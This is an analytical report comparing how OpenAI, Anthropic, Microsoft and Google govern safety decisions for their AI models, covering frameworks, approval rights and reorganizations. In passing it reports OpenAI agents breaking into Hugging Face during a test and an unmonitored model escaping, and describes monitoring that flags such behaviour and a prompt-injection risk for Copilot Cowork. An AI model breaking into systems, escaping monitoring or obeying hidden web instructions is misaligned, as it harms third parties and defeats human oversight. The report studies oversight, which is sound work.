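Few companies disclose what their responsibility executives may decide, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more than most. Each publishes a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on how it tests its strongest models for severe risks and what it does about the results. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, decides after a committee advises him, and a board committee can stop him. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides together with an officer who has a written duty to approve models.

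### OpenAI's route from test to release

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It created a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee that reviews the evidence on severe risks. A second version followed in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised clearer guidance on how the company evaluates and governs these risks.

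The second version tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each, it sets two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and *Critical* if it could open up entirely new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A new model that might help with cyberattacks would go through these steps:

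1. Staff test the model and report on what it can do.
2. SAG, whose members are OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for more tests.
3. If the model has reached High, staff must put safeguards in place before its release. If it has reached Critical, they also need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.
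4. SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do.
5. Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "oversees" the process and makes expert recommendations, so its role is advisory. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also says that SAG evaluates safeguards and gives recommendations. The newsletter AiNews adds that OpenAI expects its leaders to follow SAG's guidance. They probably do so most of the time, but SAG can't make them. Altman also appoints SAG's members for one-year terms that he can renew. If a member opposed an important launch, he could let their term run out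 instead of dismissing them.

The head of preparedness makes no separate decision in this process. They influence the first step by designing the tests, and can influence the later steps only by persuading other people.

Only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can veto a release. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman gave up his seat. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it strengthened the committee's position on paper by agreeing with California's attorney general that the SSC could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. The committee would be part of the nonprofit foundation's board, and its chair would not sit on the company's board. The chair should therefore find it easier than any employee to refuse Altman.

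However, the SSC has to step in to stop a release that Altman has already approved, whereas a qualified person at a medicines factory can hold back a batch by not certifying it. The committee also relies heavily on management to tell it what the tests found, and its part-time directors may have only days to judge a technical question that has divided the staff.

### A rewrite that has yet to appear

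OpenAI may soon replace the second version. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

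OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by mid-November. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model as Critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. None of the publications listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 is a replacement. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, but that document explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach at that time.

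OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, leaves more room for discretion. It describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life, from research to public release. The results "may be reviewed" with SAG, and the SSC oversees them. If the new framework uses the same wording, someone will have to decide which results SAG sees, and could keep a difficult case from it. But "may" could also reflect the larger number of reviews. A committee of senior people cannot examine every internal experiment, so sending it only the serious cases would be sensible.

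### Three heads of preparedness in three years

OpenAI has often changed the person in charge of preparedness.

| Head of preparedness | In the post | Next job at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | Research on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to mid-2025 | Recruiting |
| Vacant | Mid-2025 to February 2026 | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Risks of AI that improves itself |

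Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the team's first head. When he moved, Altman put Quiñonero Candela in charge along with Lilian Weng, who ran the wider safety systems group and left the company later that year. The post was then vacant for at least half a year before OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic.

None of the three lost his job at OpenAI, and there is no public evidence that Altman moved any of them for raising objections. Even so, such short tenures weaken the post. Peters and his co-authors found that any improvement in ratings took three or four years to appear after a CSO's appointment, and each head of preparedness had about a year at most. That left little time to build the relationships that responsible AI staff in other companies describe as their main source of influence. It is also harder to hold anyone responsible for a test that one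 head designed, a second ran and a third interpreted.

### The reorganization of July 2026

OpenAI has always had other senior safety posts besides the head of preparedness. Johannes Heidecke joined the company in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. His work included the tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 he announced he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

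Chen said in a statement that OpenAI wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The same argument for early involvement favors persuasion over a late veto.

The difficulty is that Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. If researchers want to start a training run and safety staff want another month of tests, she can decide before anyone above her hears of the disagreement. The equivalent at the invented heater company Birch would be a safety officer who reported to a vice president who also ran heater design. The officer could still object, but she would first have to take her objection to someone whose own project it would delay.

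Combining the jobs also has an advantage, because a manager who runs research can delay researchers' work without first persuading another department. In August, for example, when OpenAI was tightening its security, Glaese said that people could not go on with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But she was speaking weeks after a public embarrassment, when nobody at OpenAI could easily have argued for carrying on as before. Her remark is therefore little evidence of what she would do if the risk were less obvious and a competitor were about to release a model.

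### Whether OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without first asking OpenAI for comment, and later admitted that it should have.

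OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

The two accounts have more in common than the denial suggests. In both, different people lead the work on different dangers, and OpenAI's statement does not mention a head of preparedness. Scandinaro has moved to a narrower subject, the implications of AI that can improve itself. OpenAI may still have a preparedness team, but the job it advertised in December 2025, which put one person in charge of testing for all severe dangers, seems to no longer exist, or at least to have been added to Jain's other responsibilities.

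There is a reasonable case for spreading the work across teams. As The Next Web points out, warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, because the people who write them don't build the models. A biologist who works with the engineers every day will see problems earlier and know which safeguards are practical. Many security departments have spread out their staff for this reason. Kalev and colleagues found that committees drawn from several departments did at least as well for women in management as full-time diversity staff.

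But those committees gave their members a shared goal, and someone still had to look at the whole company. Suppose the cyber and biology leads each consider a new model's risk just acceptable. Each might change her mind if she knew how close the other had come to refusing. Under the old arrangement, the head of preparedness would have known. Now either Jain, who also runs the rest of safety, or SAG has to notice. The new arrangement will also work badly if the leads' performance reviews depend on shipping the products they check, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether they do.

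OpenAI describes the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. Employees who own shares, including those who check the models, have an interest in a successful listing. Jan Leike, who led an earlier safety team at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety for "shiny products". He now works at Anthropic, a competitor, but he also had direct experience of asking OpenAI for resources.

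### Twenty percent of the compute

An AI safety team needs computing power (*compute*) to train and test models, so compute matters as much as salaries. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, a more precise promise than most companies have made in public to the people who check their conduct.

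In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this, and the sources may have had grievances, but their account is consistent with what Leike said under his own name.

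The promise was also smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The team would get 20 of them over four years, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company was using 500 units a year by the third year, the team's share that year would be 1%. The announcement didn't require an even spread, so OpenAI could have provided almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule, as long as it caught up by July 2027, three years after the team was disbanded.

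OpenAI's record on the test of budget is poor. The superalignment team nominally had a large allocation of compute, but other people decided when to release it. The head of the team had to ask for it each time, in competition with products that made money. Some CSOs are in the same position when they announce a target but need the company's ordinary approval for every new furnace.

In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for a training run. The monitoring checks every token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on all models at or above a certain level of capability.

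This is probably a more dependable way to provide compute for safety than the pledge of 2023, because nobody has to request it and a team cannot train a model without setting aside compute for the monitoring. But OpenAI introduced the monitoring only after an unmonitored model had escaped. The compute also goes to a safeguard that OpenAI has already chosen, so safety researchers can't use it to study dangers nobody has thought of yet. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is also giving more compute to research on how its models reason, but gives no figure.

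### The Responsible Scaling Officer's six duties

Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the person who carries it out is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, gives this officer six duties:

1. Propose changes to the policy when needed.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
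3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, to see whether they are consistent with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources".
5. Receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy.
6. Decide what the policy means when its wording is unclear.

The second duty gives the RSO a stronger decision right than any safety employee has in OpenAI's published process. Anthropic needs his approval, so he can hold up a model by withholding approval, much as a qualified person can hold back a batch. The third duty, also unusual, is to review contracts. A large customer might want a version of a model with weaker safeguards, and the RSO is supposed to see the contract in time to object before Anthropic has promised anything. But the policy only lets him review contracts, and it does not specify what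 happens if he finds a problem.

The fourth duty, overseeing the allocation of resources, is harder to interpret. It could mean deciding how much compute and staff the safety teams get, or only complaining when they get too little. The policy sets no budget, minimum share of compute or number of staff. This makes the duty harder to break, but the policy promises less on resources than OpenAI did in 2023.

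Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work, and hopes these goals will force it to find resources for work that conflicts with commercial priorities. There is some sign that they help. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them, including the launch of several ambitious security research projects. However, launching projects is easier than completing them, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. An RSO who wants more engineers can at least point to a public goal that Anthropic will miss without them.

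The RSO seems to have good access to information. Every three to six months, specialists draft a *Risk Report* on the dangers of Anthropic's models, and other employees criticize the draft. The chief executive and the RSO receive both the report and the criticism. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the full report. Now most of them get a version with a few passages removed, though at least 200 employees can still read the whole report. Anthropic said some material had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change slightly reduces the number of people who could notice if the RSO ignored something.

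The fifth and sixth duties are in tension with the second, because the same person approves a model, interprets the rule under which he approved it, and receives complaints that he applied it wrongly. Anthropic has reduced this problem by letting employees report to at least one executive outside the RSO's chain of command. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets an update every quarter, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were wise.

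These checks have caught some lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It described the lapses as minor. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had little reason to publish them, unless it thought that admitting minor lapses would make its larger claims more believable.

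### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

The chief executive and the RSO jointly make the "ultimate determination" on whether a Risk Report is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. The RSP does not specify who decides if they disagree.

Suppose Amodei wants to release a model that the RSO thinks would give too much help to someone making a biological weapon. On the most literal reading of the RSP, the release has to wait because it lacks one of the two approvals, which gives the RSO a veto in practice. But Amodei runs the company, and the RSP doesn't say who appoints the RSO or who may dismiss him. If Amodei can replace him with someone more willing to sign, he can get around the veto. Either of them might also take the dispute to the board. That seems the most natural solution for a disagreement at this level, and Anthropic could easily have written it into the policy.

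Amodei could not quickly get around the RSO by changing the policy, because the two propose changes together and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Still, Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, some with only small clarifications.

The joint decision procedure applies to Risk Reports, which come out a few times a year, and Anthropic may release several models between reports. The company must publish a separate risk analysis for a much more capable model, but the RSP does not expressly require both signatures on it. The RSO's authority over a single launch therefore rests on his general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and he also interprets what "relevant" means.

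The standards he applies have also become less definite. Earlier versions of the RSP listed the controls a model needed at a given level of capability. The 2026 versions mostly call for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic found the lists too rigid, and admitted in February that ruling out one of its thresholds required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Because a refusal now rests on the RSO's opinion of an argument, his role is even less like that of the qualified person, who applies fixed limits.

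Anthropic might conclude that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but still justify its own model by arguing that it adds little to the danger from competitors' models. The company calls this a *marginal risk analysis*. If such an argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the LTBT must also approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO.

Anthropic's requirement for extra signatures when a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision is sensible, because every developer can point to the others and go ahead while the total risk grows. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, but its published conditions concern evidence and disclosure, not who must sign. The weakness of Anthropic's rule is that the RSP does not specify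 who determines whether the comparison played a major role. Presumably the chief executive and the RSO do, which means they decide whether they need anyone else's permission.

### A co-founder as the safety officer

Anthropic has given the post to two of its co-founders. Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, was RSO for about a year from 2023. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Kaplan appears to be the latest holder Anthropic has announced, but the July 2026 policy does not name the officer. Anthropic publishes the officer's six duties and could reasonably publish the officer's name as well.

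If Kaplan still holds the post, he is probably much harder to push aside than any of OpenAI's heads of preparedness. He has worked with Amodei since before Anthropic existed, and his early research on how models improve with size shaped the industry, so nobody can credibly say he doesn't understand the technology. Dismissing a co-founder for refusing to approve a model would quickly become public and might drive away staff who joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He also doesn't need to worry about finding another job. In practice, he has better access and more protection from removal than the written rules suggest.

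Kaplan's independence is less certain, because as chief science officer he helps build the models that he approves as RSO. The Berlin regulator fined a company over the same kind of conflict in its data protection officer's job. Because he wants much the same thing as the people he checks, Kaplan could also misjudge a risk in good faith, as Pernell and her co-authors say CROs did with derivatives.

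He also has money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives estimates of up to $2 trillion for the company's value when it goes public. At that value, a co-founder with a hypothetical 1% stake would have $20 billion, and would lose $200 million on paper if delaying a model reduced the company's value by 1%. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce the personal loss to $40 million. Someone that rich might not care about the loss, but he may well care about his company's place in the industry, particularly if he believes a less careful developer would take the lead.

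Anthropic could keep the advantages and reduce the conflict by splitting the job. A co-founder could stay responsible for the policy, while a second officer with a fixed salary and no part in building models would have to countersign each approval. When Anthropic appointed Kaplan, it also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy. That person would take over much of the daily work, but coordinating teams does not include the right to refuse approval, so the conflict would remain.

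### The trust and the founders' votes

An RSO who cannot persuade Amodei would have to turn to the board, so it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share prospectus of October 26, states that the LTBT generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of them. The trustees do this through a special class of shares with no economic value, so they gain nothing from a higher share price and are more independent of commercial targets than anyone else in the process.

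The prospectus also sets out a new counterweight. Just before the sale, Anthropic will issue a single share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders will win these votes even if every other shareholder opposes them. The Los Angeles Times slightly exaggerates when it complains that public shareholders will have no voice at all, since ordinary shares do carry votes.

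This arrangement could help or hurt safety. It protects the founders from investors who might want to dismiss them for delaying a profitable model. But McCandlish and Kaplan are among the seven founders, as is Amodei, so the people who have served as RSO belong to the group that the trust is supposed to balance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Employees will have their own class of shares, which vote only on limited matters. If he is right, the trust's control of the board is strong against outside investors but weaker against founders and employees acting together.

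The LTBT has also had trouble keeping its seats full. In 2026, The Information reported that it was down to three trustees from its usual five, after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he judged the company less strictly as a trustee. But if trustees can expect a senior job at the company they oversee, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the ban on financial interests was meant to remove such reasons.

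The remaining trustees included Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it described his work as an economist and central banker. He has seen how institutions ignore warnings, but he would probably need help to judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was adequate. The trust would probably benefit from a member who knows how to evaluate AI models, just as a bank's risk committee seems to benefit from a director who knows finance.

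Since April 2026 the trustees have had another way to get that knowledge. They can require an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receive regular briefings from the company. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish their disagreements. This could strengthen the RSO considerably in a dispute with Amodei, because the trustees could ask an independent specialist which of the two was right, but they would first have to learn of the dispute. Anthropic sends them the Risk Report promptly after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, and the RSP has no step for the RSO to report that he refused to approve it.

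## The responsible AI posts at Microsoft and Google, and the four companies compared

AI models are only part of what Microsoft and Google sell, so their responsible AI staff spend much of their time reviewing ordinary products, such as an email assistant or a health chatbot. At Microsoft, a named officer runs these reviews, but executives the company does not name make the final decision on its most powerful models. Google relies mostly on councils for its reviews.

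### Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer

Natasha Crampton has been Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer since 2019 and is the first person to hold the post, according to *Natasha Crampton*, a profile by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. She signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) with that job title, and an article by her that Microsoft published on September 1, 2026, still listed it. She was previously lead counsel to the Aether Committee, which advises Microsoft on responsible AI, according to the UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*.

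Crampton has held her job for seven years, far longer than any of OpenAI's heads of preparedness stayed. That has given her time to get to know the product teams and to see which of her rules they ignore. But an officer can also last by avoiding fights she would lose, so her tenure alone is weak evidence of authority.

Crampton leads the Office of Responsible AI, which writes Microsoft's rules on AI, helps product teams follow them and reviews the riskier projects. The office also works with governments and others on new laws. This should help her inside the company, because she can warn product managers early about what regulators will require. It also puts her in an awkward position, because the same office checks Microsoft's conduct and represents its interests when legislators decide how strict the laws should be.

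The Responsible AI Council is the most senior body for these questions. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead it, and it meets every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. Microsoft describes it as the place where leaders confront difficult questions, so a serious dispute between Crampton and a product division would probably go to the council, whose members have their own products to ship. If the launch were a week away, Smith or Scott would presumably have to settle the dispute between meetings.

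Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also regularly meet the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. McDonnell and her co-authors linked such committees to greater receptivity to activists, but that does not mean the directors could judge a technical objection to an AI model or would hear of one in time.

It is unclear who Crampton's direct superior is. It may be Teresa Hutson, who runs the Trusted Technology Group, although the two signed *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* as equals (Hutson and Crampton, 2025). Either way, the council gives Crampton a route to Smith and Scott.

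### The standard and the review of sensitive uses

Crampton's office works from a rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and updated it in 2022. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild it in the year to mid-2026. The new version has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI that it deploys. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in certain situations. For example, if a chatbot holds long personal conversations, the product team must prevent humanlike behavior and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people.

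Written requirements like these help the reviewers because a product team can't dispute that the requirements exist. But emotional entanglement is hard to measure, so the team can still easily dispute whether its chatbot meets them.

Projects that could do serious harm get an additional *sensitive use* review. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could greatly affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples include a system that decides which patients get healthcare first, a safety alarm in a factory, and cameras in public places that could restrict people's right to assemble. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* divides the review into identification, assessment and mitigation. In practice it goes roughly like this:

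1. An employee who is building the product, or adapting it for a customer, notices that it may meet one of the criteria.
2. The team notifies the Office of Responsible AI. This is compulsory, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).
3. The office's reviewers and the product team work out what could go wrong. If the product is high-risk, Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group of specialists independent of the product teams, attacks it to find weaknesses.
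4. The product team measures the risks, adds safeguards and tests them.
5. Before the release, assessment staff check that the team has dealt with the risks. Microsoft often releases the product to a small group first.

Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through this review because it acts on a user's behalf. The reviewers and the Red Team identified the main risks, such as hidden instructions on a web page that make the agent do something its user never asked for. The product team then ran its own tests and made the agent ask before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft released Cowork to early users in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

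The product team therefore tested the safety of Cowork, which it presumably wanted to launch. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but does not say higher than what. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the company brought in more outsiders. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged whether its answers were clear and safe before some American adults got access in May 2026. A reviewer who can compare the product team's results with the clinicians' depends much less on what the team chooses to tell her.

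From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases, or about nine a week. That is nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved AI agents or similar software that acts with some autonomy. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and the life sciences. Microsoft separately counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features over the same twelve months.

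Microsoft breaks the sensitive use cases down by subject but not by result, so outsiders cannot tell how many the office refused, changed or approved as submitted. The number of cases measures the reviewers' workload rather than their power. Even a count of refusals could understate that power, because a product team that expects a refusal may drop the idea before submitting it.

Microsoft's descriptions also leave it unclear whether the reviewers can refuse a product. The 2026 report mostly describes their work as guidance, which would mean they can only advise. But Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes a central process for evaluating and approving releases, based on a "consensus-driven framework". A single reviewer could hold up a launch if consensus means that everyone has to agree, but in many offices it means that the last person to object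 eventually gives in.

Another weak point comes before the review begins, when employees answer a small set of factual questions about a generative AI product and software uses the answers to assign the requirements it must meet. For example, a team building a tool that ranks job applicants might be asked whether the tool makes hiring decisions. The team could truthfully answer no, because a recruiter decides, and the product may then get light requirements even if recruiters never look past the first ten names. Microsoft reports that it has added quality controls to catch wrong classifications. With about 2,500 products a year, it could hardly have an expert classify each one from scratch.

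### Who decides on Microsoft's frontier models

Crampton has a much smaller written role in decisions about Microsoft's most advanced models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; highly autonomous AI; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A model goes through these steps:

1. Staff test its general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, at several points during training and again before release. They repeat the tests at least every six months.
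2. If the model does well enough to count as a frontier model, they test it for the dangerous capabilities themselves and rate each one low, medium, high or critical.
3. If any rating is high or critical, they add safeguards and test again. The rating has to come down to low or medium.
4. The "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program", or their delegates, receive the results and a recommendation to deploy the model. The recommendation must argue that the risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the risk that remains, and that the safeguards will allow secure deployment.
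5. These executives or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether the recommendation is an honest attempt to find out what the model can do.

The framework mentions the chief responsible AI officer only once, as the person who reviews changes to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts them. That gives Crampton some influence on the rules but no stated role in applying them to a model. Smith and Scott are the most likely decision-makers, since they lead the Responsible AI Council, but they could delegate the decision to Crampton or to someone closer to the product. Microsoft could clarify this by publishing the decision-makers' job titles.

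The framework also provides only for a recommendation in favor of deployment. Staff who think a model is too dangerous can presumably decline to write one, and deployment should then wait. But the framework does not specify who has to write the recommendation, so an executive who does not want to wait could ask someone else.

The framework's firmest commitment, on paper, is that Microsoft will stop developing and deploying a model if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, and will not resume until it can. This is stronger than a duty to consider the risk, but someone has to decide that the safeguards are insufficient, and a safety specialist and a product manager would disagree about that.

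Written thresholds would help settle such a disagreement, but Microsoft has them for only three of the five dangers. For example, a model gets a high cyber rating if it would meaningfully help someone of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks. For loss of control and manipulation, the company is still researching how to test models and how much risk to accept. An employee who worries that a model might resist being shut down therefore has no agreed limit to cite.

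Staff may also consider how much help a model gives beyond what people can already get from existing tools, including models that anyone can download. This resembles Anthropic's marginal risk analysis, but Microsoft's framework does not require extra signatures when such an argument plays a major role.

In other respects the framework protects the people who do the testing fairly well. Experts independent of the developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and Microsoft promises that they will not face retaliation, but that promise does not stop an executive from overruling them. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process.

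Microsoft also sells models that other companies have trained, including OpenAI's. The framework covers a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further for a particular purpose, if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It also covers any model subject to certain AI laws.

A separate review partly fills this gap. Hutson and Crampton reported that their colleagues oversaw the release of every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. In October 2023 Microsoft also described a joint board with OpenAI that would review frontier models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies. Such a board could give Microsoft's safety staff a say over models they did not build. The company's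 2026 framework does not mention the board.

### Seven dismissals and four hundred staff

In 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team and dismissed seven people. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported that most of the team's other members had already moved elsewhere in the company. Crampton said Microsoft had put some of these specialists into its user research and design teams because in its experience this was a better way to spread responsible practices.

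Microsoft's total responsible AI staff grew at about the same time, from 350 people to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, according to *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* (Nguyen, 2024). The closure affected seven people, or 2% of 350, so by headcount it hardly mattered.

The total is a poor measure of independent scrutiny, though. In May 2023 Crampton counted nearly 350 people but said that only 129 worked on responsible AI full time, while the rest did it as part of another job. The total includes an engineer who spends one day a week on safety filters and four on new features. She may do more for safety than a full-time critic, but her manager probably judges her mainly on the features.

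The closure could therefore have weakened Microsoft's responsible AI work in a way that the total number of staff does not reflect. A company that replaces seven people who question products with fifty who make the safeguards work has more responsible AI staff, but it may hear fewer objections. Ali and colleagues also found that reorganizations break up the relationships on which ethics specialists depend. On the other hand, designers may listen more readily to someone on their own team. To find out which effect was larger, one would have to ask the designers whether anyone still raised the same problems a year later.

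### Google's principles and the people who applied them

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program. The principles set out seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights.

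Google then set up a review process with three levels, which Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, described that December. A Responsible Innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts advised on the technology, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. The reviewers could escalate a case, but the executives decided it. Microsoft's reviewers have similar authority, but Google's also had a published list of things the company had promised not to build.

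In January 2024 WIRED reported that Google was splitting up the Responsible Innovation team after its leader, Jen Gennai, had left the role. Much of the work moved to the trust and safety organization, which deals with abuse of Google's products. In April, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also moved the responsible AI researchers to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people who build the company's main models. Two years later, OpenAI gave much the same reason for putting its safety teams under a research executive. Both arrangements have the drawback that the reviewers answer to people who want the model finished.

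### What the 2025 revision took from the reviewers

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter set and dropped the list of AI applications it would not pursue. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and due diligence, and still refers to international law and human rights. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security.

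When Google revised its AI principles in 2025, reviewers lost their simplest argument against a project. Suppose a team had proposed software that picks targets for a drone. Under the 2018 principles, a reviewer could point to the list of prohibited uses if the software's main purpose was to injure people. Anyone who wanted to go ahead had to explain why the list did not apply or persuade Google to change it publicly. Under the 2025 version, the reviewer has to show that the harm would outweigh the benefits, and an executive can disagree in good faith.

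The loss was probably smaller in everyday work. Most of what Google builds has little to do with weapons, so the list would never have decided most reviews. It was also open to interpretation, since software that sorts drone footage does not injure anyone by itself, and a determined team could have argued that injury was not its principal purpose. But the list mattered for large contracts with armed forces and governments, where a reviewer most needs more than her own opinion to rely on.

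### The councils at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has two internal councils for responsibility and safety. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and partnerships against the AI Principles. In 2025 its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the division's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its work on responsibility. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led that council. Anca Dragan led the research on AI safety and alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Google may have changed some of these posts since.

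Ibrahim reports to Hassabis, who reports to Pichai. She can probably get an answer from Hassabis faster than a safety researcher can. As chief operating officer, she also has to keep the division running smoothly, which includes releasing its models on time. Legg, like Jared Kaplan at Anthropic, is a founder with great scientific authority who wants the technology to succeed.

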